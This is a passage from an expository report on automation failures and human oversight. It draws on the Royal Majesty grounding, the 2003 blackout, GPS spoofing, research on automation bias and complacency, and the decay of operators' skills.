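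The ship had an independent source in Loran-C, a radio navigation system with transmitters on land. It showed the correct position when the ship grounded, and the NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned on the voyage. But the autopilot accepted only one receiver at a time and could not compare GPS with Loran-C, and the last officer on watch treated Loran-C as a backup in case GPS failed. An earlier watch officer testified that he had compared the two positions twice that afternoon and found them about a mile apart. His testimony is hard to reconcile with the ship's position that evening, when it passed a buoy many miles west of its planned route. The NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking.

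Even a crude automatic comparison would have been enough to detect the drift. In the open sea near Bermuda, the two receivers could differ by up to a mile when both were working, so suppose the alarm was set to sound at a difference of two miles. With a steady drift of half a knot, it would have sounded after about four hours, more than a day before the grounding. The NTSB recommended such comparisons, along with alarms that keep sounding until somebody silences them. It also recommended that designers carry out a failure modes and effects analysis, which examines how each component could fail and what would follow. That analysis would probably have shown that one loose cable could mislead the autopilot without setting off the position alarm.

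### The alarm system stops without a sound

On 14 August 2003, a blackout spread from Ohio across the north-eastern United States and part of Canada, cutting power to about 50 million people. Shortly after 14:14, nearly two hours before the final collapse, the alarm software stopped working in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* explains that FirstEnergy had no alarm to report that the alarm system had failed. Without one, operators could not tell from the absence of alarms whether the grid was running normally or the alarm system had stopped working.

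The rest of the computer system generally kept collecting valid measurements. If the operators had known that the alarms had failed, they could have searched for problems by checking the displays one by one, but they didn't know, so they had no reason to try.

At 14:27 a major transmission line that FirstEnergy shared with a neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, switched off and back on. The neighbour telephoned five minutes later to ask about it, but FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm or log entry for the event. Either the neighbour was mistaken or the log was broken, so the call was an unplanned test of the alarm system. But the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that the operators used their outdated information to discount what outsiders told them. Another major line failed at 15:05 without their knowledge.

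The Midwest Independent Transmission System Operator, which monitored the regional grid, said that it also had at least three conversations with FirstEnergy as the trouble grew, according to Shepard (2003), in *Line Failure Alarm System May be Cause of Blackout*. An analyst had switched off the automatic trigger for the regional monitor's main analysis program while fixing an error, then forgot to switch it back on and went to lunch. Later the program failed again because it treated a disconnected line as working, and an operator wrongly confirmed that the line was in service. A phone call to the organisation responsible for that line settled the matter at about half past three. The call succeeded because the people making it already knew that something was wrong with their own picture of the grid, while FirstEnergy's operators had no such doubt when others called them.

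A regular test can show operators whether the alarm system is working. For example, a program can create a test alarm every minute, and a separate timer at the operator's desk can sound if the test alarm doesn't arrive. The test alarm must pass through the same software as real alarms. FirstEnergy's computers paged an engineer when their servers failed at 14:41 and 14:54, but the alarm software had stopped earlier, and neither the operators nor the support staff noticed.

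Operators can also learn from an absence of alarms. Suppose a control room gets one alarm every five minutes on average, at random times. The chance of half an hour without any is $e^{-6}$, or about 1 in 400. Real alarms come in bursts, so the true chance is higher, but a long silence on a busy day is still a reason to test the alarm system.

NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the report of the North American grid reliability council, excluded the alarm processor's failure from the causes and listed only what people and organisations had decided, done or failed to do. This does not really conflict with the technical account, because someone also decided to install an alarm system that did not show whether it was working.

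### The system compensates for a growing fault

A good controller removes the symptoms of a fault as well as its effects. On China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP, the outer engine on the right wing failed, and the engines on the left kept pulling the nose to the right. A pilot would normally correct this with the rudder, but the autopilot could work only the control surfaces on the wings, and it used them to steer against the uneven thrust until it reached its limit. Both the falling airspeed and the pilots' control wheel, which the autopilot was holding well to the left, were signs of trouble. PlaneCrashInfo, an online accident database, blames the captain for being preoccupied with the engine, relying too much on the autopilot and not using the rudder.

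The crew were in cloud when the autopilot stopped steering and the aircraft rolled over, and they at first mistook the extreme angles on their instruments for an instrument fault. The aircraft fell 32,000 feet, and 17 of the 274 people aboard needed emergency treatment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Flameout... Flameout...!’ Tape Tells Terror of Jetliner’s 32,000-Foot Plunge* (1985). The NTSB later listed the flight among accidents in which pilots failed to monitor their instruments during automated flight. That is fair, but the choice of instruments also matters. A pilot who checks only whether the aircraft is holding its course learns little, because the autopilot is working to hold it.

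The water tank from earlier in this report shows what to display instead. Suppose, to use invented figures, that its supply valve can pass 100 litres a minute and the users draw 60. A leak starts and grows by one litre a minute every hour. The level starts to fall only after 40 hours, when the valve is fully open. But if the screen compares the flow through the valve with the flow to the users, the operator can see after 10 hours that 10 litres a minute are unaccounted for, which leaves 30 hours to find the leak before the level starts to fall.

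Designers can therefore show operators how hard the system is working and how close it is to its limit, and warn them well before it gets there. But effort also varies for harmless reasons, such as gusts of wind or a rise in demand, so an alarm based on effort alone would often go off when nothing is wrong. The flow meter on the users' pipe solves this problem for the tank because it accounts for changes in demand, but it is one more instrument to buy and maintain.

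### An outsider corrupts a shared signal

People outside a ship or aircraft can interfere with its satellite navigation. Jamming drowns out the satellites' weak signals, and spoofing replaces them with false ones. In Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind* (2026), the head of the Royal Institute of Navigation describes how the two combine. A jammed receiver loses the real satellites and searches for anything resembling them. It then locks on to the stronger false signal and starts using it.

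Jamming alone is fairly easy to notice because the position disappears. Spoofing is more dangerous because the receiver seems to be working normally. Kassas explains in *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals* that ships broadcast their GPS positions to one another to avoid collisions, so a false position also reaches nearby ships and coastal authorities. Agreement between their displays and the ship's own is therefore not evidence that the position is correct.

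GPS interference with ships grew sharply in 2026. The maritime intelligence firm Windward counted more than 1,100 commercial ships disrupted on 28 February, the day US-Israeli strikes on Iran began (Hunt, 2026, *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*). The interference made some ships appear to be at airports or at a nuclear power plant. Another firm, Lloyd's List Intelligence, logged 1,735 events on 655 vessels up to 3 March. The two firms must count differently, since Windward found more ships in a shorter period. Windward's count for 7 March was over 1,650 ships (Shukla, 2026, *GPS Jamming Explained*). In the third quarter, Windward counted an average of 5,131 jamming incidents a day worldwide and a total of 124,235 different vessels affected (PortNews, 2026, *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS*).

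Official counts are harder to find and cover less. India's government confirmed 1,951 cases of GPS interference between November 2023 and November 2025. Dagens PS's *Rekordmånga GPS-störningar i Östersjön* (2026) reported 30 cases so far in 2026 at a measuring station on the Danish island of Bornholm, compared with 16 in all of 2025. Interference affected about 200 flights a day over the Gulf and Israel in mid-2025, according to Arabian Business' *GPS jamming, spoofing continue to threaten global infrastructure after 500% surge* (2025).

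Few of these incidents end in accidents. The institute's head attributes two groundings and one collision in 2025 to interference, at a total cost of nearly $100 million. Even if there were others, crews evidently cope almost every time. A cargo-ship captain told Dagens PS that GPS failed for a full day between Gdańsk and Gotland on 29 July 2026. The autopilot stopped working, so somebody had to stand and steer by hand with a magnetic compass. The captain said this method works but is less exact and takes more labour.

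A crew can easily tell that a position is false if it places their ship inside an airport, but not if it is only half a mile off, and near a shoal half a mile can be enough to ground a ship. To detect an error of that size, the crew need a source that does not use satellites. The Swedish maritime authority recommends at least two independent ways of fixing a position, such as radar and visual landmarks, and also advises carrying paper charts. But the authority has received reports of interference with radar too, and some channels in the Baltic now have only electronic markers in place of the buoys that crews could have used to check their position.

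Airliners have a good alternative to GPS in inertial navigation, which tracks the aircraft's movements with onboard sensors, without outside signals. Its error grows with time, so many aircraft use GPS to correct it. A false GPS signal can then make the corrected position wrong, so pilots need to be able to see the uncorrected one.

### What protection costs

Measuring the actual state of a valve or a tank usually means putting a sensor in an awkward place, with its own cable, calibration and faults, and owners notice the expense. Twenty-five years after Three Mile Island, the BWR Owners' Group's *Regulatory Relaxation for the Post Accident SRV Position Indication System* (2004) argued on behalf of a group of US reactor operators for relaxing the requirement for separate valve-position indication. The group may have been right, since an indicator is less useful if other instruments reveal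 an open valve just as quickly.

For a few vital readings, designers can connect a display directly to the sensor, with no computer in between. Many plants use level sensors that send a current of 4 milliamps when the tank is empty and 20 when it is full. A needle gauge on the same wire shows the level even when every computer is down. It also shows when the wire is broken, because the current drops to zero and the needle falls below "empty", where no real level could put it. Gauges take up panel space, so designers have to decide in advance which readings need one. They also have to choose each gauge's range. The President's Commission found that several instruments at Three Mile Island went off the scale because nobody had designed them to follow an accident. A gauge with a wider range can follow one, but it is harder to read precisely in normal operation.

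The broken wire is an example of an obvious failure, one that looks different from normal operation. A display can go blank instead of keeping its last value, and an alarm circuit can carry current all the time, so that a power cut sets it off. The Buncefield switch looked the same whether or not it was working. Devices that fail obviously cause needless alarms and stoppages. If each of 20 tanks has a switch that stops the filling when it breaks, and each switch breaks once in ten years, the depot will have two unnecessary stoppages a year. Staff at Buncefield believed that slowing the main pipelines could bring a financial penalty. A designer can reduce needless stoppages by fitting three switches to each tank and requiring two to agree, but this triples the cost of switches and testing.

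An alarm system can easily send a regular signal to show that it is working, but the timer that checks for this signal can also fail. A second timer added to check the first could fail too. In practice, somebody therefore has to press a test button, for example at the start of each shift.

Raw data takes up the operator's attention. Showing all of it would overwhelm the operator, as the flood of alarms did at Three Mile Island, but showing it only on request can leave it out of sight. Buncefield's supervisors had one screen for all their tanks, and on the night of the accident the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows. A reasonable compromise is to show the raw reading beside the processed one for the few quantities that matter most. On a ship's bridge, that could mean showing the positions from two different receivers.

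A backup that works on a different physical principle is usually less accurate than the main source, so it seems redundant as long as the main source works. The United States shut down its Loran-C transmitters in 2010, when GPS had made them look obsolete. Losing satellite navigation for seven days would cost shipping, ports and fishing about £1.5 billion, according to a UK government assessment cited by PortNews. If the chance of such an outage were 1% a year (an invented figure), a backup that prevented the whole loss would be worth about £15 million a year to these industries. No backup would prevent all of it, but the estimate also leaves out aviation and other users of the signals.

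Contacts outside the control room are easy to maintain, but listening to them takes time just when the operators are busiest. Outsiders can also be hard to understand. About two hours before the *Royal Majesty* grounded, a fishing boat radioed a cruise ship at roughly the *Royal Majesty*'s true position. The calls were in English but did not sound urgent, and they came in the middle of a conversation in Portuguese. The NTSB thought it reasonable that the officer did not respond, since the position was about 17 miles from where the officer believed the ship to be. The basic weakness of outside reports is that people judge them against the display that may be wrong. A control room can counter this with a standing rule that operators check the display before dismissing any outside report that contradicts it.

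### When sources disagree

Pilots have a procedure for unreliable airspeed that they can begin before they know which of the conflicting readings is wrong. An airliner measures its airspeed with small forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. Ice can block several tubes at once, as happened on Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Two readings that agree may therefore both be false, so the procedure does not begin by accepting the majority reading.

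The pilots first switch off the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the guidance bars on their displays, since all of these may be acting on the false speed. They then set the nose angle and engine power to fixed values they have memorized. On many versions of the Boeing 737, with the flaps retracted, these are 4 degrees above the horizon and 75% engine speed. The values differ between aircraft types, but in each type a given angle and power produce a predictable speed at a given weight and altitude. Neither reading depends on the blocked tubes, because gyroscopes or similar sensors supply the angle and the engines' rotation supplies the power.

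Once the aircraft is stable, the pilots look up more exact settings in a table and compare each speed indicator with the speed the table predicts. They can also check the indicators against their ground speed, allowing for wind, but ground speed may come from GPS, which is suspect where spoofing is common. If no indicator proves reliable enough to use, they continue to fly by angle and power until they land.

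Other operators can use the same order of steps. They first stop the system from acting on doubtful data and put the process into a condition that is safe whichever source is right, and only then work out which source to believe. At a fuel depot, operators can stop filling the tank and measure it by hand. At Three Mile Island, the operators could close a second valve in the same line as the stuck relief valve. Closing it would have done little harm if the relief valve had been shut all along, and it stopped the leak when they finally tried it, 2 hours and 22 minutes into the accident. The NTSB said the officer on the *Royal Majesty* should have responded to unexpected lights by widening the radar's range, looking the lights up on the chart, checking Loran-C, and calling the captain and the navigator if doubt remained.

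Putting a system into a safe condition can be disruptive. A grid operator who suspects a dangerous overload may have to cut off customers, which is a drastic step to take on the basis of one phone call. In such cases the operator has to investigate before acting, and needs to know in advance how much time the process allows.

The airspeed procedure has drawbacks. Some blockages clear within a minute or so, so the pilots sometimes give up the autopilot for a brief fault. They also have to remember the settings correctly under stress and fly by hand at high altitude, where they seldom practise and the margin for error is small.

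## Whether operators consult the independent source

Pilots can start the unreliable-airspeed procedure only after they notice that something is wrong with their readings. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* did not notice that their position readings were wrong, although they had a working Loran-C receiver.

Psychologists have found four reasons why people fail to use available information: fading attention during a long watch, automation complacency, automation bias and the out-of-the-loop problem. One accident can involve all four, but a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, a break every half hour helps an operator whose attention is drifting but does little for an alert operator who believes a wrong diagnosis.

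### Attention on a long watch

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed echoes late in a watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of their job. A pointer moved round a blank clock face one small step a second, and about a dozen times every half hour it jumped two steps at once. Servicemen watched it alone for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double jump. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour.

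Most of the decline came early, and then it levelled off. Mackworth's watchers still caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps at the end, so Bainbridge's claim that nobody can keep effective watch for more than about half an hour is too strong. The task was harder than most control-room work in one respect, because a double jump leaves no trace. A wrong tank level stays on the screen, so an operator who misses it at one glance may catch it at the next. The task was easier in another respect, because the watchers knew exactly what to look for and it appeared about two dozen times an hour, whereas a plant operator may wait months for a fault and then not recognise it.

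Researchers still dispute why attention declines. Young and Stanton, who reviewed theories of attention and studies of automation, propose that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when there is little to do. If they are right, a designer can't assume that an operator with an easy job will have attention to spare when a fault suddenly makes the job hard.

### Fewer checks on a reliable system

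People also miss automation failures when they are busy, which boredom can't explain. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had 24 people without flying experience work on a simplified flight task. They kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated system watched the engine gauges and corrected faults. The system occasionally failed to correct a fault, and the participant had to notice. Participants whose system had constant reliability caught only about a third of these failures, while those whose system alternated between high and low reliability caught about four in five.

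The gauges were not hard to read, since participants caught most failures when watching them was their only task, even when the automation's reliability was constant. They missed more when they had other work to do at the same time. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that automation complacency occurs under these conditions, that experts show it as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not eliminate it.

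People only partly match their checking to the system's record. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire for measuring the tendency toward complacency, cites research in which people caught more failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand. So people paid less attention to the gauges even when the system had a visibly poor record.

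### Following wrong advice

Automation bias can occur only with a system that gives advice or is supposed to raise an alarm. In an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 80 student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid and half with instruments alone. The students with the aid had a much lower response rate than the others, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000).

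This result does not show whether the students with the aid looked at their instruments. Dietrich Manzey's research group in Berlin built a task that records whether people check the raw data. Participants supervise the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When a valve jams or leaks or a sensor fails, an automated aid names the fault, and the participant orders a repair. The tank levels, gas flows and graphs needed to check the diagnosis stay hidden until the participant clicks on them, and each then appears for ten seconds. The computer logs which of them a person opened before accepting the aid's answer. For most faults, two to four readings are enough to confirm or refute the diagnosis. The readings are an independent source because the aid's error lies in its interpretation of them. Participants first spend hours learning to diagnose faults by hand, and the experimenters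 warn them that the aid may be wrong.

In an experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke Hüper and Manzey (2008), five of the 24 people who worked with this aid (21%) accepted a wrong diagnosis. They had mostly checked too little. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, describes a second experiment with 23 engineering students. They opened an average of 60% of the relevant readings, and 74% of the students accepted the wrong diagnosis. On the earlier faults, when the aid was still right, the students who later caught its error had opened 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who missed it.

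Operators who check the independent source can still accept a wrong diagnosis. In the first of two larger experiments reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) gave 42 engineering students one of three versions of the aid, while 14 others worked without one. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly before it got one wrong. The students opened an average of 93.5% of the readings strictly needed to check the aid. Yet 18 of the 42 accepted the wrong diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had opened every reading needed to refute it. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

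The timing of the clicks suggests that students who missed the error looked at the readings without taking in what they showed. They spent no longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, whereas students who caught the error spent longer, presumably because something didn't fit.

The second experiment tested this more directly, with 88 students. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the student filled in a questionnaire about what the readings had been. Eleven students accepted the diagnosis, and six of them had skipped necessary readings. The other five had opened them all, but four could not correctly report what they had seen, and three remembered a nitrogen flow as normal when it had been far too low. Only one student knew that the data contradicted the aid and followed the aid anyway, and he could not clearly say why. Among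 the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling the readings.

Four people are a small sample on which to base a theory, and the questionnaire can't fully distinguish failing to take in a number from forgetting it a moment later. But Manzey and colleagues describe a simulator study with a similar result, in which pilots looked at the display that showed which mode their automation was in and still made errors about the mode.

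*Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, gives a range of 20% to 75% for how often people followed wrong advice in the group's earlier experiments. No single figure from those experiments would apply to a real control room. The aid was also well worth having, because students who used it diagnosed nearly all ordinary faults correctly, compared with 91% for those without it. If 43% of people always accepted its wrong answers, as in the first experiment, the aid would have to be wrong about more than one fault in five before students did better without it. The case for checking its answers is that doing so could remove most of the remaining errors.

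Wrong advice can mislead professionals too. Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on the wings or tail, with or without a computerised aid. Correct advice improved the pilots' decisions considerably, but wrong advice made their decisions worse than having no aid, even though they could feel from the aircraft's motion that the advice did not fit.

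An experiment in medicine found larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less for very experienced readers, from 82% to 46%, but they still got more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions wrong, even with the image in front of them. An AI product that erred on 30% of cases would probably not stay in use for long, so these figures don't predict error rates in a hospital.

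*Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study from practice in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. Unnecessary drug treatment followed in 10%. Clinicians can check such a diagnosis against the raw data, the heart tracing, which normally accompanies the computer's reading.

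### Slow to take over

An operator may notice the fault, distrust the system and still be slow to act. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this in 1995 with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules, helped people make decisions and then failed. People who had used it took longer to decide after it failed. They also had a poorer grasp of the situation, which Endsley and Kiris attributed mainly to switching from working things out themselves to watching a program do it. Manzey and colleagues note that the slowdown was greatest with a version that carried out its own plan after the user agreed to it.

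The Berlin experiments found a weaker form of the same effect. After two hours with the aid, the students had to manage six faults without it. Those whose aid had only diagnosed faults or recommended actions kept the oxygen level in range better than they had at the start, thanks to practice, while those whose aid had also carried out the repairs did slightly worse than at the start. No group got worse at diagnosis, possibly because all the students had kept checking the aid's diagnoses. An experiment this short provides little evidence about the loss of ability over months.

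In air defence, a few seconds can matter. During both Gulf wars, Patriot missile batteries shot down ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode while operators monitored the system. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army Research Laboratory paper, count this as a success. But they also report an unacceptable number of attacks on friendly forces, which they attribute to misclassified radar tracks. To overrule a classification, an operator has to know where the track came from and how it has behaved. An operator who starts looking for this information when the system is about to fire is unlikely to find it in time.

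Hörhager (2025), in *Aircraft automation and human performance*, analysed 496 airliner incidents from a NASA database of safety reports. Pilots mostly rate automation well and accident rates are falling, but in critical situations automation can increase pilots' workload and reduce their awareness of what is going on. Incident reports can't show how often this happens, because uneventful flights don't generate them.

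### When it makes sense to check less

Skipping a check is sometimes reasonable. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the students gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but unnecessary and kept opening the ones they needed. This saved effort and had no downside. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki have argued on similar grounds that people should be called complacent only if they check less often than an ideal observer would.

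How often an ideal observer would look depends on the stakes. Let p be the chance that the system's answer is wrong, q the chance that a check reveals the error, L the loss that catching it prevents, and c the cost of one check. Checking pays if

$$p\,q\,L>c$$

Suppose a diagnostic aid is wrong about one fault in 200, a check reveals 80% of its errors, and each check takes two minutes. (These figures are invented.) Catching one error then takes an average of 250 checks, or more than eight hours. If the only consequence of a wrong diagnosis is an hour spent replacing a sound valve, it's sensible not to check. If the operator takes in only half of what the readings show, the check reveals only 40% of errors, so careless checking is dangerous and also takes twice as long for each error caught.

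This reasoning depends on knowing p, and the operator usually doesn't. An aid that misdiagnoses 14% of faults has a 5% chance of getting twenty in a row right. To rule out an error rate above one in 200 with the same confidence, the operator would need to see about 600 correct diagnoses in a row, which takes more than eleven years at a plant with one fault a week. A diagnosis counts towards that total only if somebody finds out whether it was right. In the Berlin simulation, a warning light stays red after a wrong repair, but a patient who takes an unnecessary drug may never show any sign of the mistake.

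The error rate can also change. A software update, an ageing sensor or an unusual operating condition can suddenly make a good aid unreliable, and an operator who has stopped checking will find out late. Checking a random sample of diagnoses partly solves this. If an update makes the aid wrong about one fault in ten, an operator who checks one diagnosis in five will find the first error after about 50 faults on average, compared with ten if they check every diagnosis. That may be good enough for valves but not for a reactor, where L is so large that a single uncaught error could outweigh the effort of all the checks combined. A reactor operator should therefore check even when errors are extremely rare.

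An operator who skips a check saves two minutes, but any resulting loss often falls on the plant's owner or neighbours instead. The formula also leaves out a benefit of checking, because each check updates the operator's understanding of the process and so helps them take over faster.

Checking also has less obvious drawbacks. Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, reviewed 52 papers on how people work with automation. They report that working with an automated system can at first take more mental effort than doing the task without it, though the effort falls as people learn. They also describe a laboratory experiment in which people whose system far outperformed them felt they were contributing too little and intervened more often than necessary. Such intervention can lower performance, especially when people have several tasks. The Berlin students,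 by contrast, reported a lower workload with the aid, which took over more work than checking it added. An organisation that orders operators to check everything should therefore find out what they stop doing to make time for it.

The Berlin students skipped more steps when a diagnosis was harder to verify. They completed almost 98% of the steps needed to verify a simple diagnosis, but 91% for the most complex ones, which required trying out a control action and watching the effect. Those who skipped steps on the complex diagnoses were mainly students whose aid also did the repairs. They opened the readings but tended to leave out the control actions.

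### What helps

Warnings alone do little, since every student in these experiments heard that the aid might be wrong and many still followed it. Experiencing an actual failure works better. In the experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, participants who saw wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it could fail. Participants made only five errors in total, too few to show much about whether this experience also prevented errors. The 88-student experiment gives better evidence. Half the students saw a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and only 4.5% of them accepted the next wrong one, compared with 20% of the others. Their trust in the aid slowly recovered as it correctly diagnosed about twenty faults in a row, but they kept opening more than 97% of the necessary readings.

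However, practice with one kind of failure did not protect students against another. Bahner and colleagues trained half of their students with an aid that failed to report two of ten faults. When the aid later missed a fault in the test, 18% of these students missed it too, against 80% of those who had only received a warning. But both groups were equally likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, students who had seen wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more carefully, but paid no more attention when the aid reported nothing. Trainers therefore need to stage a failure of each function that operators rely on. The students who had only been warned also learned quickly during the test, and only 22% of them missed the second fault that the aid failed to report. But it isn't safe to let operators learn this way if the first failure might destroy the plant.

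All these training experiments used students or other people new to the task, and tested the effects only within hours. The results from professionals are less encouraging. In 2001 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported a simulator study with professional aircrews, in which neither training about automation bias nor on-screen prompts to verify the automation had a measurable effect. Parasuraman and Manzey likewise concluded in their review that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. These findings don't settle whether professionals would benefit from experiencing real failures, because explaining a bias to people differs from letting the system mislead them. Researchers should run that experiment with working operators and test them again months later.

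Another approach is to have people form their own judgement before they see the system's. This is attractive because, in the first Berlin experiment, 13 of the 14 students without an aid correctly diagnosed the fault that misled so many of the others. But people don't always stand by a correct judgement. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, a review of software for planning cancer treatment, cites a study of a diagnostic program in which clinicians dropped their own correct decision for its wrong advice in 6% of cases. That figure leaves out the cases in which the program corrected a clinician's mistake, so it doesn't show that the advice did harm overall. It does suggest that the organisation should record the person's first judgement and have someone look again when it differs from the system's. Few organisations will do this for every decision, because it would take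 up most of the time that the system was meant to save.

Giving operators time may help even if they don't make a separate judgement. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Lorenz and others with an aid that acted on its own unless the operator vetoed it within a fixed interval. People with this aid spent longer checking its diagnoses and performed better when the aid failed altogether. Operators gain nothing by hurrying when the interval is fixed. However, time pressure differed between the groups and practice had a strong effect, so the experiment is only weak evidence.

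Compulsory cross-checks and logs are popular because a manager can audit them. But an audit can confirm only that somebody opened a reading or wrote down a number, and they may have done either without taking it in. Bainbridge's objection to written logs therefore applies to clicks too, since the students who opened a reading and then misremembered it would have passed any audit. In a better log, the operator would write down the expected value first and then its difference from the actual reading, which nobody can do by copying. This is a suggestion that no experiment has yet supported.

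Displays can make it easier to check the automation and notice changes. Vu and colleagues cite a nuclear power study in which operators supervised the automation better when they could see which of its components were running and how these worked together. This is one of the few remedies with a good result from the kind of operators who would use it. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, tested a more unusual display, a vest that vibrated on the side a hazard came from. They had 18 postgraduate students and research staff monitor a simulated self-driving car and a drone. The vest raised participants' ratings of their own awareness, with or without screens, and did not increase their workload. However, such ratings tend to reflect people's confidence more than their knowledge. Each trial was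 also short and had a hazard about ten seconds in, so participants had no time to stop paying attention.

Another limitation is that the vest vibrates only when the system has detected a hazard. It can alert an operator whose mind has wandered, but it cannot warn of a hazard the system has missed. Any display driven by the system has the same limitation.

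## How skill and knowledge decay when intervention is rare

An operator who notices that the system is wrong still has to do the task without it. Bainbridge expected operators to get worse at this as automation took away their practice. Psychologists have since measured how quickly trained abilities fade, and researchers have tested airline pilots and doctors with their automation switched off.

### What an operator loses

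People who stop controlling a process by hand get worse at judging the size and timing of control actions. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, describes an Airbus crew who chose to land by hand in fairly good weather at East Midlands airport in England. They had not selected a guidance mode, so their displays did not prompt them to descend, and the aircraft ended up slightly too high. They then turned the guidance off and flew by the basic instruments. They had enough distance left to correct the error, but the aircraft oscillated around the correct path and lost too much speed, and its tail hit the runway. Investigators found no fault in the aircraft and named the pilot's inadequate manual skill as a significant factor.

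Operators also forget procedures, especially emergency procedures they rarely carry out. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) cites a study in which only 5% of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after they first qualified. Diagnostic skill is also at risk, because operators seldom have to work out what is wrong when the system names the fault.

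An operator's picture of what the process is currently doing fades much faster than any of these, within minutes of their attention moving elsewhere. Stephen Casner, a NASA psychologist, told Inside Science that pilots have to build this picture, rely on it and keep updating it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work". In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked pilots in a simulator about every two minutes what they were thinking about. When the autopilot was flying, the pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they were flying by hand on the basic instruments. Even a fully practised pilot whose attention has wandered needs time to rebuild the picture when taking over.

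### Losses per month

The best measurements concern procedural skills, which always involve some bodily movement, such as steering a vehicle or giving CPR. Tatel and Ackerman (2025), in *Procedural skill retention and decay*, combined 1,344 results from 457 reports. Each result compares people's performance at the end of training with their performance after a gap. The studies used different scales, so the review converts every change into standard deviations, which measure how much people in a group differ from one another.

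Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month of the gap, and speed by 0.06. People lost half of the accuracy they gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half of the speed after about 13 months.

It is tempting to multiply 0.08 by six and conclude that half a year without practice costs 0.48 standard deviations. That is too low, because the line that best fits the results does not start at zero. In Tatel's dissertation, an earlier version of the analysis with nearly the same data, the line for accuracy is roughly

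$$\text{loss}=0.25+0.08\times\text{months}$$

and the line for speed starts at 0.14. The table gives the losses that these lines predict. Its last column shows where someone who was exactly average at the end of training would then rank among people who have just finished it, assuming that scores follow a normal curve.

| Measure | Months without practice | Loss in standard deviations | Share of the training gain left | New rank of an average trainee |
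|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6 | 0.72 | 52% | 24th percentile |
| Accuracy | 12 | 1.18 | 20% | 12th percentile |
| Speed | 6 | 0.52 | 72% | 30th percentile |
| Speed | 12 | 0.90 | 52% | 18th percentile |

The practical effect of such a loss depends on how much error the process allows. As an invented example, suppose that newly trained operators of the water tank overshoot a new level by 10 centimetres on average, with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres, and that the tank overflows if the overshoot reaches 15 centimetres. About 5% of the operators would then spill water. If a year without practice raised the average overshoot to 13.5 centimetres, the average would still be below the rim, but 31% of operators would cause a spill.

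### Where the straight line misleads

The starting loss of 0.25 suggests that people lose some accuracy soon after training and then decline more slowly, which a straight line cannot show. Tatel also tried curves, and one fitted the accuracy results better. But it implied that people improve again after long enough without practice, so he kept the line.

The straight line is also unrealistic over longer periods. It predicts that after two years people will have lost 2.12 standard deviations of accuracy, which is more than the 1.49 they gained from training and would leave them less accurate than before they were trained. If the gain instead halved every 6.5 months, 28% of it would remain after a year and 8% after two. The two methods give similar answers at one year, so an organisation can use either as a rough guide for the first year, but the straight line is unsuitable after that.

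Even the figures for one year rest on few studies. Of the 493 gaps researchers tested, 44% were shorter than a week, and only 14 were longer than a year. Tatel left out two of those 14, one of five years and one of ten, because they would have distorted the line.

The rate of decay also varies widely between tasks. The length of the gap in practice explained only about 14% of the variation between studies in lost accuracy, and 5% of the variation in lost speed. Accuracy fell more slowly on real-world tasks than on artificial laboratory tasks, by 0.11 standard deviations a month. That difference is larger than the overall average rate of 0.08, so the average describes neither kind of task well. An operator's skill at their real job probably fades more slowly than the average suggests.

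### How relearning hides the loss

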